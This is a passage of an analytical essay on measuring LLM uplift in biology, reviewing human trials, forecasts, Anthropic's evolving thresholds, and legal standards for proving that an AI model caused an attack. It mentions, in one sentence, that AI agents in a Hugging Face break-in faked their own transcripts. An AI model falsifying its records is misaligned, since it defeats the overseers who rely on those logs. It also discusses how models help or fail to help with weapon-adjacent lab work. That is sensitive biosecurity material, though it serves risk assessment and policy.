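In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

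Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They were told what to achieve but not how, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not switch to a more striking one afterwards.

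The main measure was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

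The AI group did better on most of the other measures. Of its members, 68.8% grew the cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also analyzed the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

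A typical task also covers much less than a complete attack. If the three core tasks were independent, a gain of 1.42 on each would compound to about 2.9 over the sequence. But the estimated gain for the sequence in the same analysis was only 1.32, probably in part because people who do well at one task tend to do well at the next. Officials who measure uplift on single steps should therefore be careful about multiplying the results.

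The participants' chat logs help explain why AI did not help more. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and those who used AI most were not noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

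A much smaller trial shows how much the choice of measure can change the result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had three days to make common laboratory bacteria produce a harmless human protein, and could try a second time if they failed.

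| Measure of success | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

All three ratios come from the same ten people, and one person more or less in either group would change any of them considerably. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. A treaty that relied on trials would have to specify in advance how many attempts people get and what counts as finishing.

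Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in such trials and concentrate on describing how AI helps. One of their reasons is that nobody currently uses the results for a "go/no-go" decision. That is good advice for scientists who want to understand uplift, but under a treaty with an uplift threshold, officials would have to make that kind of decision, and they could not tell from a description alone whether a model had exceeded the threshold.

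### What a non-significant result shows

By convention, a result is statistically significant if a difference at least as large would turn up less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. If a result is not significant, chance remains a plausible explanation, but AI may still have had an effect.

So few people finished the Active Site tasks that chance could easily have reversed which group did better. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead by 7.8% to 6.6%, and the difference would still have been far from statistically significant.

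Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. At the internet group's success rate, the trial's power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. On a rough calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

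Suppose a treaty covered any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success or raised it by five percentage points. The Active Site result would not settle whether the mid-2025 models were covered, because the confidence interval for the ratio includes both 1 and 2, and a rise of five points is within the margin of error. The trial was still useful because it makes a fivefold or tenfold increase on these tasks very unlikely. A trial of this size could therefore be enough for a treaty with a high threshold, but a low threshold would require a larger trial or an easier task.

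Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, accurately reports both that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks and that the results suggest a positive trend. In a dispute, a developer would quote the first statement and its critics would quote the second, so the treaty should specify which estimate decides the dispute and what happens when a trial is inconclusive.

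Readers can also make too much of a significant result. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, 79.7% to 62.5%. But Hong and colleagues made many comparisons, and when researchers do that, a few will usually pass the 5% significance test by luck. Parties to a treaty could avoid this problem by naming one deciding measure before a trial starts.

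### Tasks on a computer or on paper

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer than with physical lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

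The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, but the odds grew faster, from 1:19 to about 1:5. If a treaty set its threshold at "fourfold uplift", these models would be above it when measured by odds ratio and below it when measured by relative risk. Drafters should specify relative risk if that is what they mean.

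The AI group's advantage disappeared in one long virology exercise, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. The AI group scored 0.53 and the internet group 0.58. The researchers suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, part of AI's benefit in other tasks came from finding the right source. That would support a developer's argument that its model only saves people time searching the literature, although one exercise with about 15 participants is weak evidence.

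Anthropic has run trials that gave experts written tasks rather than lab work, and it describes them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and risks. For Claude Opus 4.5, it asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a virus. One group used the model with its safeguards removed, and the other had only the internet. The AI group's average score was 1.97 times as high. In earlier trials, the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

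Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal of growing capability, so Opus 4.5 fell just short at 1.97. With 10 people in the AI group and 11 in the other, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful. Both groups in this trial had four days, while both groups in the Opus 4 trial had two, and the extra time raised the score of the people without AI. Comparing the Opus 4.5 group with the earlier internet group would give a ratio of about 2.4, above the threshold, but this would be unfair because the Opus 4.5 group also had the extra time. A treaty that set a legal limit at 2 would invite arguments of this kind.

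The trial of Claude Mythos Preview used a similar task. Twelve biologists worked with the model and six used only the internet. Anthropic checked each protocol for 18 possible "critical failures", errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than the internet group's. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

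Anthropic's benchmark had changed by then. For Opus 4.5, an average below 4.5 critical failures would also have counted as an important signal, but for Mythos Preview the average had to be below 1.8. The result of 4.3 missed the new benchmark but would have met the old one. Anthropic had warned that the first benchmark was very conservative and might change, and a company can reasonably revise its own tests as it learns. Under a treaty, however, a company should not be the one to change a threshold that its own model is about to cross.

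### Why the results differ

The table lists the models that each result covers, because a finding about one model does not automatically apply to its successors.

| Trial | Participants | AI models | Task | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and, late in the trial, GPT-5 | Eight weeks in a laboratory | Classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
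| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three days in a laboratory | Not stated | 4 of 5 finished with AI, 3 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | Questions and programming | On | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 21 experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Written protocol | Removed | Score 1.97 times as high with AI |
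| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | Written protocol | Removed | Significantly better with AI, but none complete |

The most informative contrast is between the Active Site trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues, because both tested novices with models of about the same age. The obvious difference is that only one group had to do physical work. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but the novice still has to recognise them and keep them free of contamination. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift is mainly digital so far, though they also mention a later analysis according to which experts have overstated the need for hands-on skill. They warn against comparing the estimates directly, because answering a question correctly is very different from completing weeks of laboratory work.

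Expertise probably matters as well, though the trials do not isolate its effect. Experts can recognise a bad answer that novices might follow, and ask a better question. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, the model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. A trial with human participants therefore measures both the model's ability and people's skill at using it, and that skill may improve even if the model does not. None of these trials gave AI to both novices and experts on the same task, so they do not show which group gains more.

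Some trials also give credit for partial success. Experts using Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high, but their protocols still averaged 5.8 critical failures, any one of which would probably have ruined the procedure. If a treaty counted only workable protocols, there might be no successes in either group, and the ratio of their success rates would be undefined. Partial scores are better for spotting progress early. Complete success is more relevant to whether a model has made a catastrophe possible, but it is so rare in these trials that they would have to be much larger to measure it.

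Safeguards do not explain the gap between the two novice trials, because Active Site found little uplift with the safety classifiers switched off, while Zhang and colleagues found a lot with safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That figure comes from participants' written comments about exam-style questions, and a person who openly asked for help with a weapon might have had more difficulty.

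Safeguards affect how far a trial's result applies to the public. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. A trial of an unprotected version would measure what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its filters, but it would greatly overstate the help an ordinary customer could get.

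### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the results. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
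|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual percentages, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they were closer than the superforecasters on the proportional effect of AI, both to the main result and to the pooled estimate of 1.4. They expected AI to raise success by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected success to double. The groups were small, so the results are weak evidence of who would do better next time. They still suggest that a treaty body should not rely on expert opinion alone when it could run a trial.

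The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about an imaginary future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecasters associated a fivefold gain in laboratory success with slightly more than twice the risk of catastrophe. These estimates are opinions about a rare event, and nobody can check them yet. Still, it makes sense that the risk rose by less than laboratory success, because some outbreaks would be accidents in which AI played no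 part, and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. A treaty body should not treat a ratio from a trial as the increase in the risk of mass death.

The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate in a repeat of the trial to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has been improving on standard tests faster than most forecasters expected, so these figures may be too low.

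### New models arrive before the results

Four new leading models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. METR, whose staff helped run it, published an account of the uses and limits of such trials. A trial takes many weeks, but a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By December, every model in the trial was at least fifteen months old.

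METR proposes using quicker tests for individual models and running large trials about twice a year to check whether those tests are still reliable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a leading AI company, and most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. METR considers skilled staff harder to find than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

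The proposal assumes that a developer can correct a mistake, for example by tightening safeguards if a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than anyone thought. METR acknowledges that this assumption fails for releases that nobody can reverse, including those of open-weight models. A treaty could accept trials after release for closed models but require them before release for open-weight ones, at least above some level of general ability. That would delay open-weight releases by months, and their developers would object.

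METR also cautions that nobody knows whether trials overstate or understate AI's real-world help. They may understate it because volunteers can be slow to learn to use a model well, and other people may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Active Site's trial may also have overstated it by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

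The system cards from the second half of 2026 contain less evidence of this kind, even though the models are stronger. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied partly on experts who tried to misuse the model and then rated its help. It also relied on a defensive biology exercise in which five biologists worked with AI specialists on protecting a crop from an invented disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant specialists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The card describes no group that attempted the task without AI, so their opinion is untested and nobody can calculate an uplift ratio. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants.

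Few other developers have published such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. Anthropic now says it may skip these trials for models that are not its most advanced, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The newest model with a published comparison against people without AI therefore appears to be Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

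In the meantime, Anthropic relies on judgement and leans towards caution. It treats Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, although it says it is hard to be fully confident either way about Mythos 5.1. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A treaty that accepted only trial results as evidence would not yet provide a basis for judging any of these models.

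The largest gap is that, as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which trained biologists did physical laboratory work with and without AI. Chan and colleagues describe junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with an AI system, but they cite this as a demonstration of the system, not a measurement of uplift. METR expects expert trials to be much harder to run than novice ones because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and potentially dangerous research needs closer supervision.

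*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site result, objects to novice trials on the grounds that experts will become dangerous first. Critics of novice thresholds make the same objection. If it is right, the best available trial provides the least evidence about the most important attackers. A treaty body has no laboratory result that applies to a group with its own scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

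## Proving the link: probability, burden and standard of proof

An uplift trial compares groups of people, but a tribunal has to decide about one attack. Suppose investigators know that the man in case A used a model, and that people like him succeed more often with such a model than without it. The tribunal still needs the probability of causation, the chance that this attack would not have happened without the model. Courts have faced the same difficulty in cases about radiation, vaccines and tobacco. For example, a doctor can rarely tell from a tumour what caused it.

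### From relative risk to probability

Experts in such cases usually start from relative risk (RR), the same ratio researchers use to measure uplift. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attempted attacks succeed without AI and 40 of every 1,000 succeed with it, so RR is 4. Ten of those 40 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 30 depended on AI. If investigators pick one of the 40 at random, the chance that it depended on AI is 30 in 40, or 75%.

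With *p*₀ for the chance of success without AI and *p*₁ for the chance with it, the calculation is:

probability of causation = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

The formula applies when RR is above 1. At an RR of 2, exactly half the successes would have happened anyway, so a claimant who must show that causation is "more likely than not" needs an RR above 2. Courts do not usually put numbers on higher standards of proof, but a 90% probability would require an RR of 10, and 95% would require an RR of 20.

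American judges have used the formula for decades. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes a 1982 ruling that a relative risk above two met the burden of proof for people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. It also quotes a court that required a ratio above 2.0 before a jury could find such statistics useful at all. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population*, some national insurance schemes apply a similar "doubling of the risk" rule to cancers that may come from work. But the rule is not universal. An American appeals court rejected a trial judge's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

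### What the trials imply

The table shows the formula's results for the two largest novice trials. Where the ratio is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which the table shows as zero.

| Result | Ratio, with 95% interval | Probability of causation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0% | 0% to 62% |
| Hong and colleagues, a typical laboratory task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 30% | 0% to 62% |
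| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks, ratio of odds | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 76% | 62% to 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks, ratio of accuracy | About 3.4 | About 71% | Not reported |

A claimant would lose on the laboratory figures, although their range extends above 50%, and would win on the computer figures across their whole range. Both trials used models of about the same age, so the result depends on which task the tribunal thinks is more like the attack.

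The 76% is slightly too high because 4.16 is an odds ratio. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) explains that the formula works with an odds ratio only to the extent that the odds ratio approximates the ratio of probabilities. The error is small here, but it could decide a closer case. If AI raised the probability of success from 30% to 50%, the ratio of probabilities would be 1.67 and the formula would give 40%. Using the odds ratio of 2.33 instead would give 57%.

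The formula does not fit some trial results. Anthropic's experts scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, but this ratio compares average marks on a written protocol, and a protocol with a better mark may still fail. The 49% that the formula gives for this ratio is therefore not a true probability.

A tribunal would ideally have a risk ratio for attacks themselves, but the nearest thing available is a forecast. Parry and colleagues report that if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become about twice as likely. A twofold risk gives a probability of causation of exactly 50%, while the laboratory ratio of five would give 80%. At exactly 50%, a claimant loses under a "more likely than not" standard but wins under an "at least as likely as not" standard.

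Even that depends on rounding. The median forecasts were 0.3% and 0.7%, a ratio of 2.3, which gives 57%. When forecasters imagined that half the people with AI succeeded in the laboratory, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 1.3%, and the same calculation gives 77%.

The forecasts also include accidental outbreaks. If investigators already know that an outbreak was deliberate, they need the ratio for deliberate outbreaks alone, which could be higher. Suppose half of the original 0.3% risk came from accidents that AI does not affect. The deliberate part would have to triple for the total to double, which would make the probability of causation for a deliberate outbreak 67%. Nobody has good enough data to choose between 50%, 57% and 67%, so I would not want a tribunal to decide a case on any of them.

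### Where the formula misleads

A trial that measures success at a task may understate AI's effect on the frequency of successful attacks, because AI may also persuade more people to attempt one. If AI makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed and triples the number of attempts, successful attacks become fifteen times as common, and the formula gives 93% instead of 80%. But a real attacker may have skilled friends whom the volunteers lacked, and the trial's ratio would then be too high for him.

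Even when the ratio is correct, the formula can understate the probability of causation. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took aspirin and lost her headache. In a large trial, 12% of people recover without aspirin and 30% recover with it. The formula gives a 60% chance that aspirin cured Ann, but it assumes that aspirin never stops anyone from recovering. If aspirin does prevent some recoveries, it must have cured more people than the formula counts to reach 30%. In the extreme case, the 12% who would have recovered without aspirin are all among the 70% who did not recover with it, so aspirin caused every recovery in the group that took it. The true probability is therefore between 60% and 100%. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

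The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity: given that the exposure and the outcome both happened, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the exposure. The formula gives its exact value if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and the exposure never prevents the outcome, a condition statisticians call monotonicity. Monotonicity is doubtful for AI. The models in the Active Site trial often gave people the wrong DNA sequences, so someone who would have succeeded with YouTube may have failed because he trusted a chatbot.

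So a low ratio does not rule out causation. The formula gives 0% for the core tasks in that trial, but all four people who completed them with AI might have failed without it. Given the trial's success rates, the probability of causation for those four could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, likewise argues that a ratio below 2 does not on its own establish whether causation is more likely than not. If the ratio is 1.42, the claimant has not proved causation with the trial, but the developer has not disproved it either.

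Greenland and Robins identify a further problem, which affects case B. Suppose doctors would normally expect 18 soldiers in a group to develop leukaemia within 20 years, but 24 do after exposure to radiation at a nuclear test. The formula attributes six of the 24 cases, or 25%, to radiation. That is right if radiation caused six extra cases and had no effect on the other 18. But radiation may instead have made all 24 soldiers develop leukaemia five years earlier, bringing six later cases into the 20-year period. Then it harmed all 24, and the share is 100%. Both explanations produce the same number of cases, and Greenland and Robins note that larger numbers would not help to tell them apart.

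A model that speeds up every attack would have the same effect. The formula counts only attacks that would not have happened by a chosen date without AI, so it leaves out many that AI brought forward. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later, and calls it a common fallacy to confuse the formula's result with the probability that the exposure caused the harm. The argument for covering case B suggests that acceleration should count. Drafters who agree should therefore not make a relative risk above 2 the only way to prove causation.

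Finally, an average can hide large differences between attackers. In another example from Dawid and colleagues, a treatment doubles the overall success rate from 18% to 36% in a trial with two groups of equal size. Success rises from 12% to 60% in the first group and falls from 24% to 12% in the second. The formula gives a probability of causation of at least 80% for somebody in the first group, but no useful lower limit for somebody in the second. If the first group were untrained attackers and the second were trained ones, the attacker's training could decide the case. Even if he died unidentified, investigators would know that five in six successful users belong to the first group, which raises the lower limit from 50% to 67%.

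That is a good reason for a treaty to require trials to report results by skill. But reporting by skill doesn't account for the fact that volunteers use AI because researchers tell them to, whereas an attacker chooses to, perhaps because he was unusually helpless without it. Pearl and Jin Tian worked out how to allow for such choices by adding data on what people do in ordinary life, but successful attackers are too rare to provide such data.

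### Attackers who would have switched models

Both novice trials compared having AI with having none. In case C, the developer will say that the comparison should be with the two rival models. Dawid and colleagues call the alternative the "counterfactual foil". If Ann had not taken two aspirins, she might have taken paracetamol or just gone to bed, and we cannot say precisely what effect the aspirins had until someone specifies the alternative.

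Let *s* be the chance that the attacker would have switched to an equally good model. The harm depended on the first model only if he needed AI and would not have switched, so the calculation becomes:

probability of causation = (1 − *s*) × (RR − 1) / RR

If he would have switched nine times in ten, 76% falls to 0.1 × 76%, or about 8%.

| Chance of switching | Probability that the harm depended on this model |
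|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 34% | 50% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 8% |

The result cannot exceed 1 − *s*, however large the uplift. Once attackers are more likely than not to have an equal alternative, no trial could prove that a single model was a but-for cause. The calculation may even favour the claimant, because it assumes that people who needed AI were no more likely to switch models than people who did not, although somebody who cannot manage alone has more reason to look for another model.

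Investigators may have direct evidence about switching. If the attacker's records show that he tried a rival's model first and it refused to help, *s* should be low, even if the two models were equally capable. If he had an open-weight model on his computer, *s* should be high.

If the treaty's test is what would have happened without any AI system, *s* drops out of the calculation and the figure remains 76%. The trial by Zhang and colleagues also fits this test better, because participants could consult several companies' models and check one against another. Its ratio measures what they gained from AI as a whole and cannot be attributed to any one developer.

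An example from Greenland and Robins shows why many people would reject the developer's defence. A machine-gun bullet kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even if the shell would have killed him anyway. On this view, the probability that the first model in case C was a cause is close to 100%, provided that its guidance was necessary to the attack as it actually happened. The 8% and the 100% measure different things, so a treaty that relies on a probability of causation has to define it.

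### How the United States pays for radiation cancers

Under an Act of 2000, the US government already uses a probability of causation to decide whether to compensate people who developed cancer after working on its nuclear weapons programme. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (2002) define this probability as the cancer risk from radiation divided by the sum of that risk and the ordinary risk. This equals (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk, or the total risk divided by the ordinary risk.

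For most claims, the process has four steps:

1. A government health institute estimates the worker's radiation dose for each year, with a range of uncertainty.
2. Officials enter the doses into a computer program with facts such as the worker's age at diagnosis and, for lung cancer, smoking history. The program's models rely largely on data about Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs.
3. The program calculates a range for the probability of causation.
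4. Officials take the 99th percentile of that range, and the worker qualifies if it is 50% or more.

The fourth step is very generous to the worker, who wins even with a best estimate of 20% if the 99th percentile of the estimate reaches 50%. Officials also resolve some gaps in the evidence in the worker's favour. If doctors know where a cancer has spread but not where it began, officials calculate the probability for each likely starting point and use the highest.

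Applying this rule to the Active Site trial would reverse the result. The best estimate for a typical task was 30%, but the top of the 95% interval was 62% and the 99th percentile would be higher still, so a claimant would win. A claimant would probably also win on the core tasks, even though people with AI did slightly worse on them, because so few people finished that the range is very wide. Since weak evidence helps the claimant under an upper-limit rule, developers would have a reason to pay for larger trials, but some would also have to pay for harm that their models probably did not cause.

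The rule is easier to defend for nuclear workers. The government employed them directly or through contractors and controlled the dose records, and paying them does not imply that anyone committed a crime. Scientists also had decades of data linking doses to cancers. An AI treaty could sensibly use an upper limit for a shared compensation fund, but a state would be unlikely to accept that limit as proof that it had broken international law.

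The scheme has two alternatives to the calculation. Members of a "Special Exposure Cohort" who develop a listed cancer do not need an individual estimate. Congress named some groups of workers, and officials can add others, mainly where records are too poor to reconstruct the doses. A treaty could make a similar exception for attacks whose logs no longer exist. The test in another part of the scheme, set out in a regulation that Chan Robles reproduces, is whether it is at least as likely as not that radiation was "a significant factor in aggravating, contributing to, or causing" the cancer. This shows that a substantial contribution test can be combined with a 50% standard.

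Another option is to pay compensation in proportion to the probability of causation. Greenland and Robins describe a proposal by Hatch under which every exposed patient would receive that fraction of the full award. At a probability of 30%, victims of an AI-assisted attack would receive 30% of their losses, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would give them nothing. However, the fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Some people develop lung cancer only because they both smoked and worked with asbestos, and they would have avoided the disease if either cause had been absent. An attack that needed both a model's guidance and material stolen from a laboratory would raise the same problem, so the treaty would need a separate rule for dividing the cost among those responsible.

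### Who should have to prove the link

Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge whose best evidence puts the probability of causation between 40% and 80%. On that evidence, whichever side bears the burden of proof loses, because the claimant can't show that causation is more likely than not and the defendant can't show that it isn't. When the evidence is as uncertain as that from the uplift trials, the outcome will often depend on who bears the burden.

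International law ordinarily requires a state to prove the facts it relies on. This rule is worth keeping because governments would be tempted to accuse rivals to embarrass them or to obtain their companies' secrets, and having to bring evidence first makes such accusations less likely.

But the evidence is often in the other country. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first case, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court left the burden of proof on Britain, but because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory, it could rely more liberally on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A state attacked with the help of a foreign company's model would be in a similar position, since the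 company may hold the only record of the model's responses to the attacker.

The court cannot be relied on to obtain such records. In the Bosnia case, Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, and the judges declined Bosnia's request to order full copies. A treaty should therefore include its own power to demand evidence. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses how much regulators depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. In recommendations for California, LawAI proposes that the state have the power to compel records and testimony, and that developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

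A further step would be to put the burden of proof on the state that hosts the developer, which can inspect the company, require it to keep logs and question its staff. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the secrecy of AI companies makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. It cites the nuclear industry, where operators stay liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. A host state that expected to carry the burden would have a strong reason to make its companies keep good records.

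The host state would also have to prove that the model made no difference, which means showing what a dead attacker would have done without it. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no logs. Logs can also be false. LawAI notes that some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in successfully faked their own transcripts. And since most leading developers are in the United States and China, a rule that presumes the host state responsible unless it proves otherwise would fall mainly on the two governments whose membership matters most, and they would probably refuse it.

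### Presumptions

Under a rebuttable presumption, the accusing state proves certain basic facts, and the tribunal then assumes the causal link unless the host state disproves it.

The International Court of Justice will not presume causation on its own. In its climate opinion, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, the court rejected both a presumption of causation and the opposite argument, that climate change has too many sources for causation to be proved. States can still agree to a presumption, but they have to write it into a treaty.

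The European Union's Product Liability Directive is a useful model. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The directive then helps the claimant in several situations:

- If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.
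- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of them was too difficult to prove.

The company can rebut each presumption. The directive's preamble adds that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works in order to show that proof is excessively difficult.

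These rules would help the families in case A only if they first proved, or persuaded a court to presume, that a model is defective if it guides an untrained man through making a weapon. Mass death by that weapon would then plainly be the kind of damage typical of the defect. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so it would not cover some open-weight models. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created a presumption for fault-based claims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues report.

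A treaty could apply its presumption once the accusing state showed three basic facts: the attacker used the model, the model gave him expert help with a difficult step, and he used that step in the attack. If the host state withheld the logs or had not required any, evidence that these facts were likely would be enough. This arrangement seems fairest to me because each state proves what it is best able to prove. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. That would be true under a presumption, because the host state would use the records to rebut it.

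Drafters must also specify what evidence rebuts the presumption. Evidence that the attacker had already completed the difficult step himself should rebut it, but evidence that he could have used a rival's model should not. Otherwise, the host state in case C would rebut the presumption every time.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

An official who needs only an early warning can accept much weaker proof than a court awarding damages. The EU's AI Act applies a weaker standard to incident reports for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system or the "reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough to require a report, and the deadline is 10 days.

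The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable likelihood", but the term must mean less than proof, because the Act lists it as an alternative to an established link. A 30% probability of causation might well satisfy it, although the same probability would not be enough to win a claim for damages. A false alarm also has few consequences. LawAI points out that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

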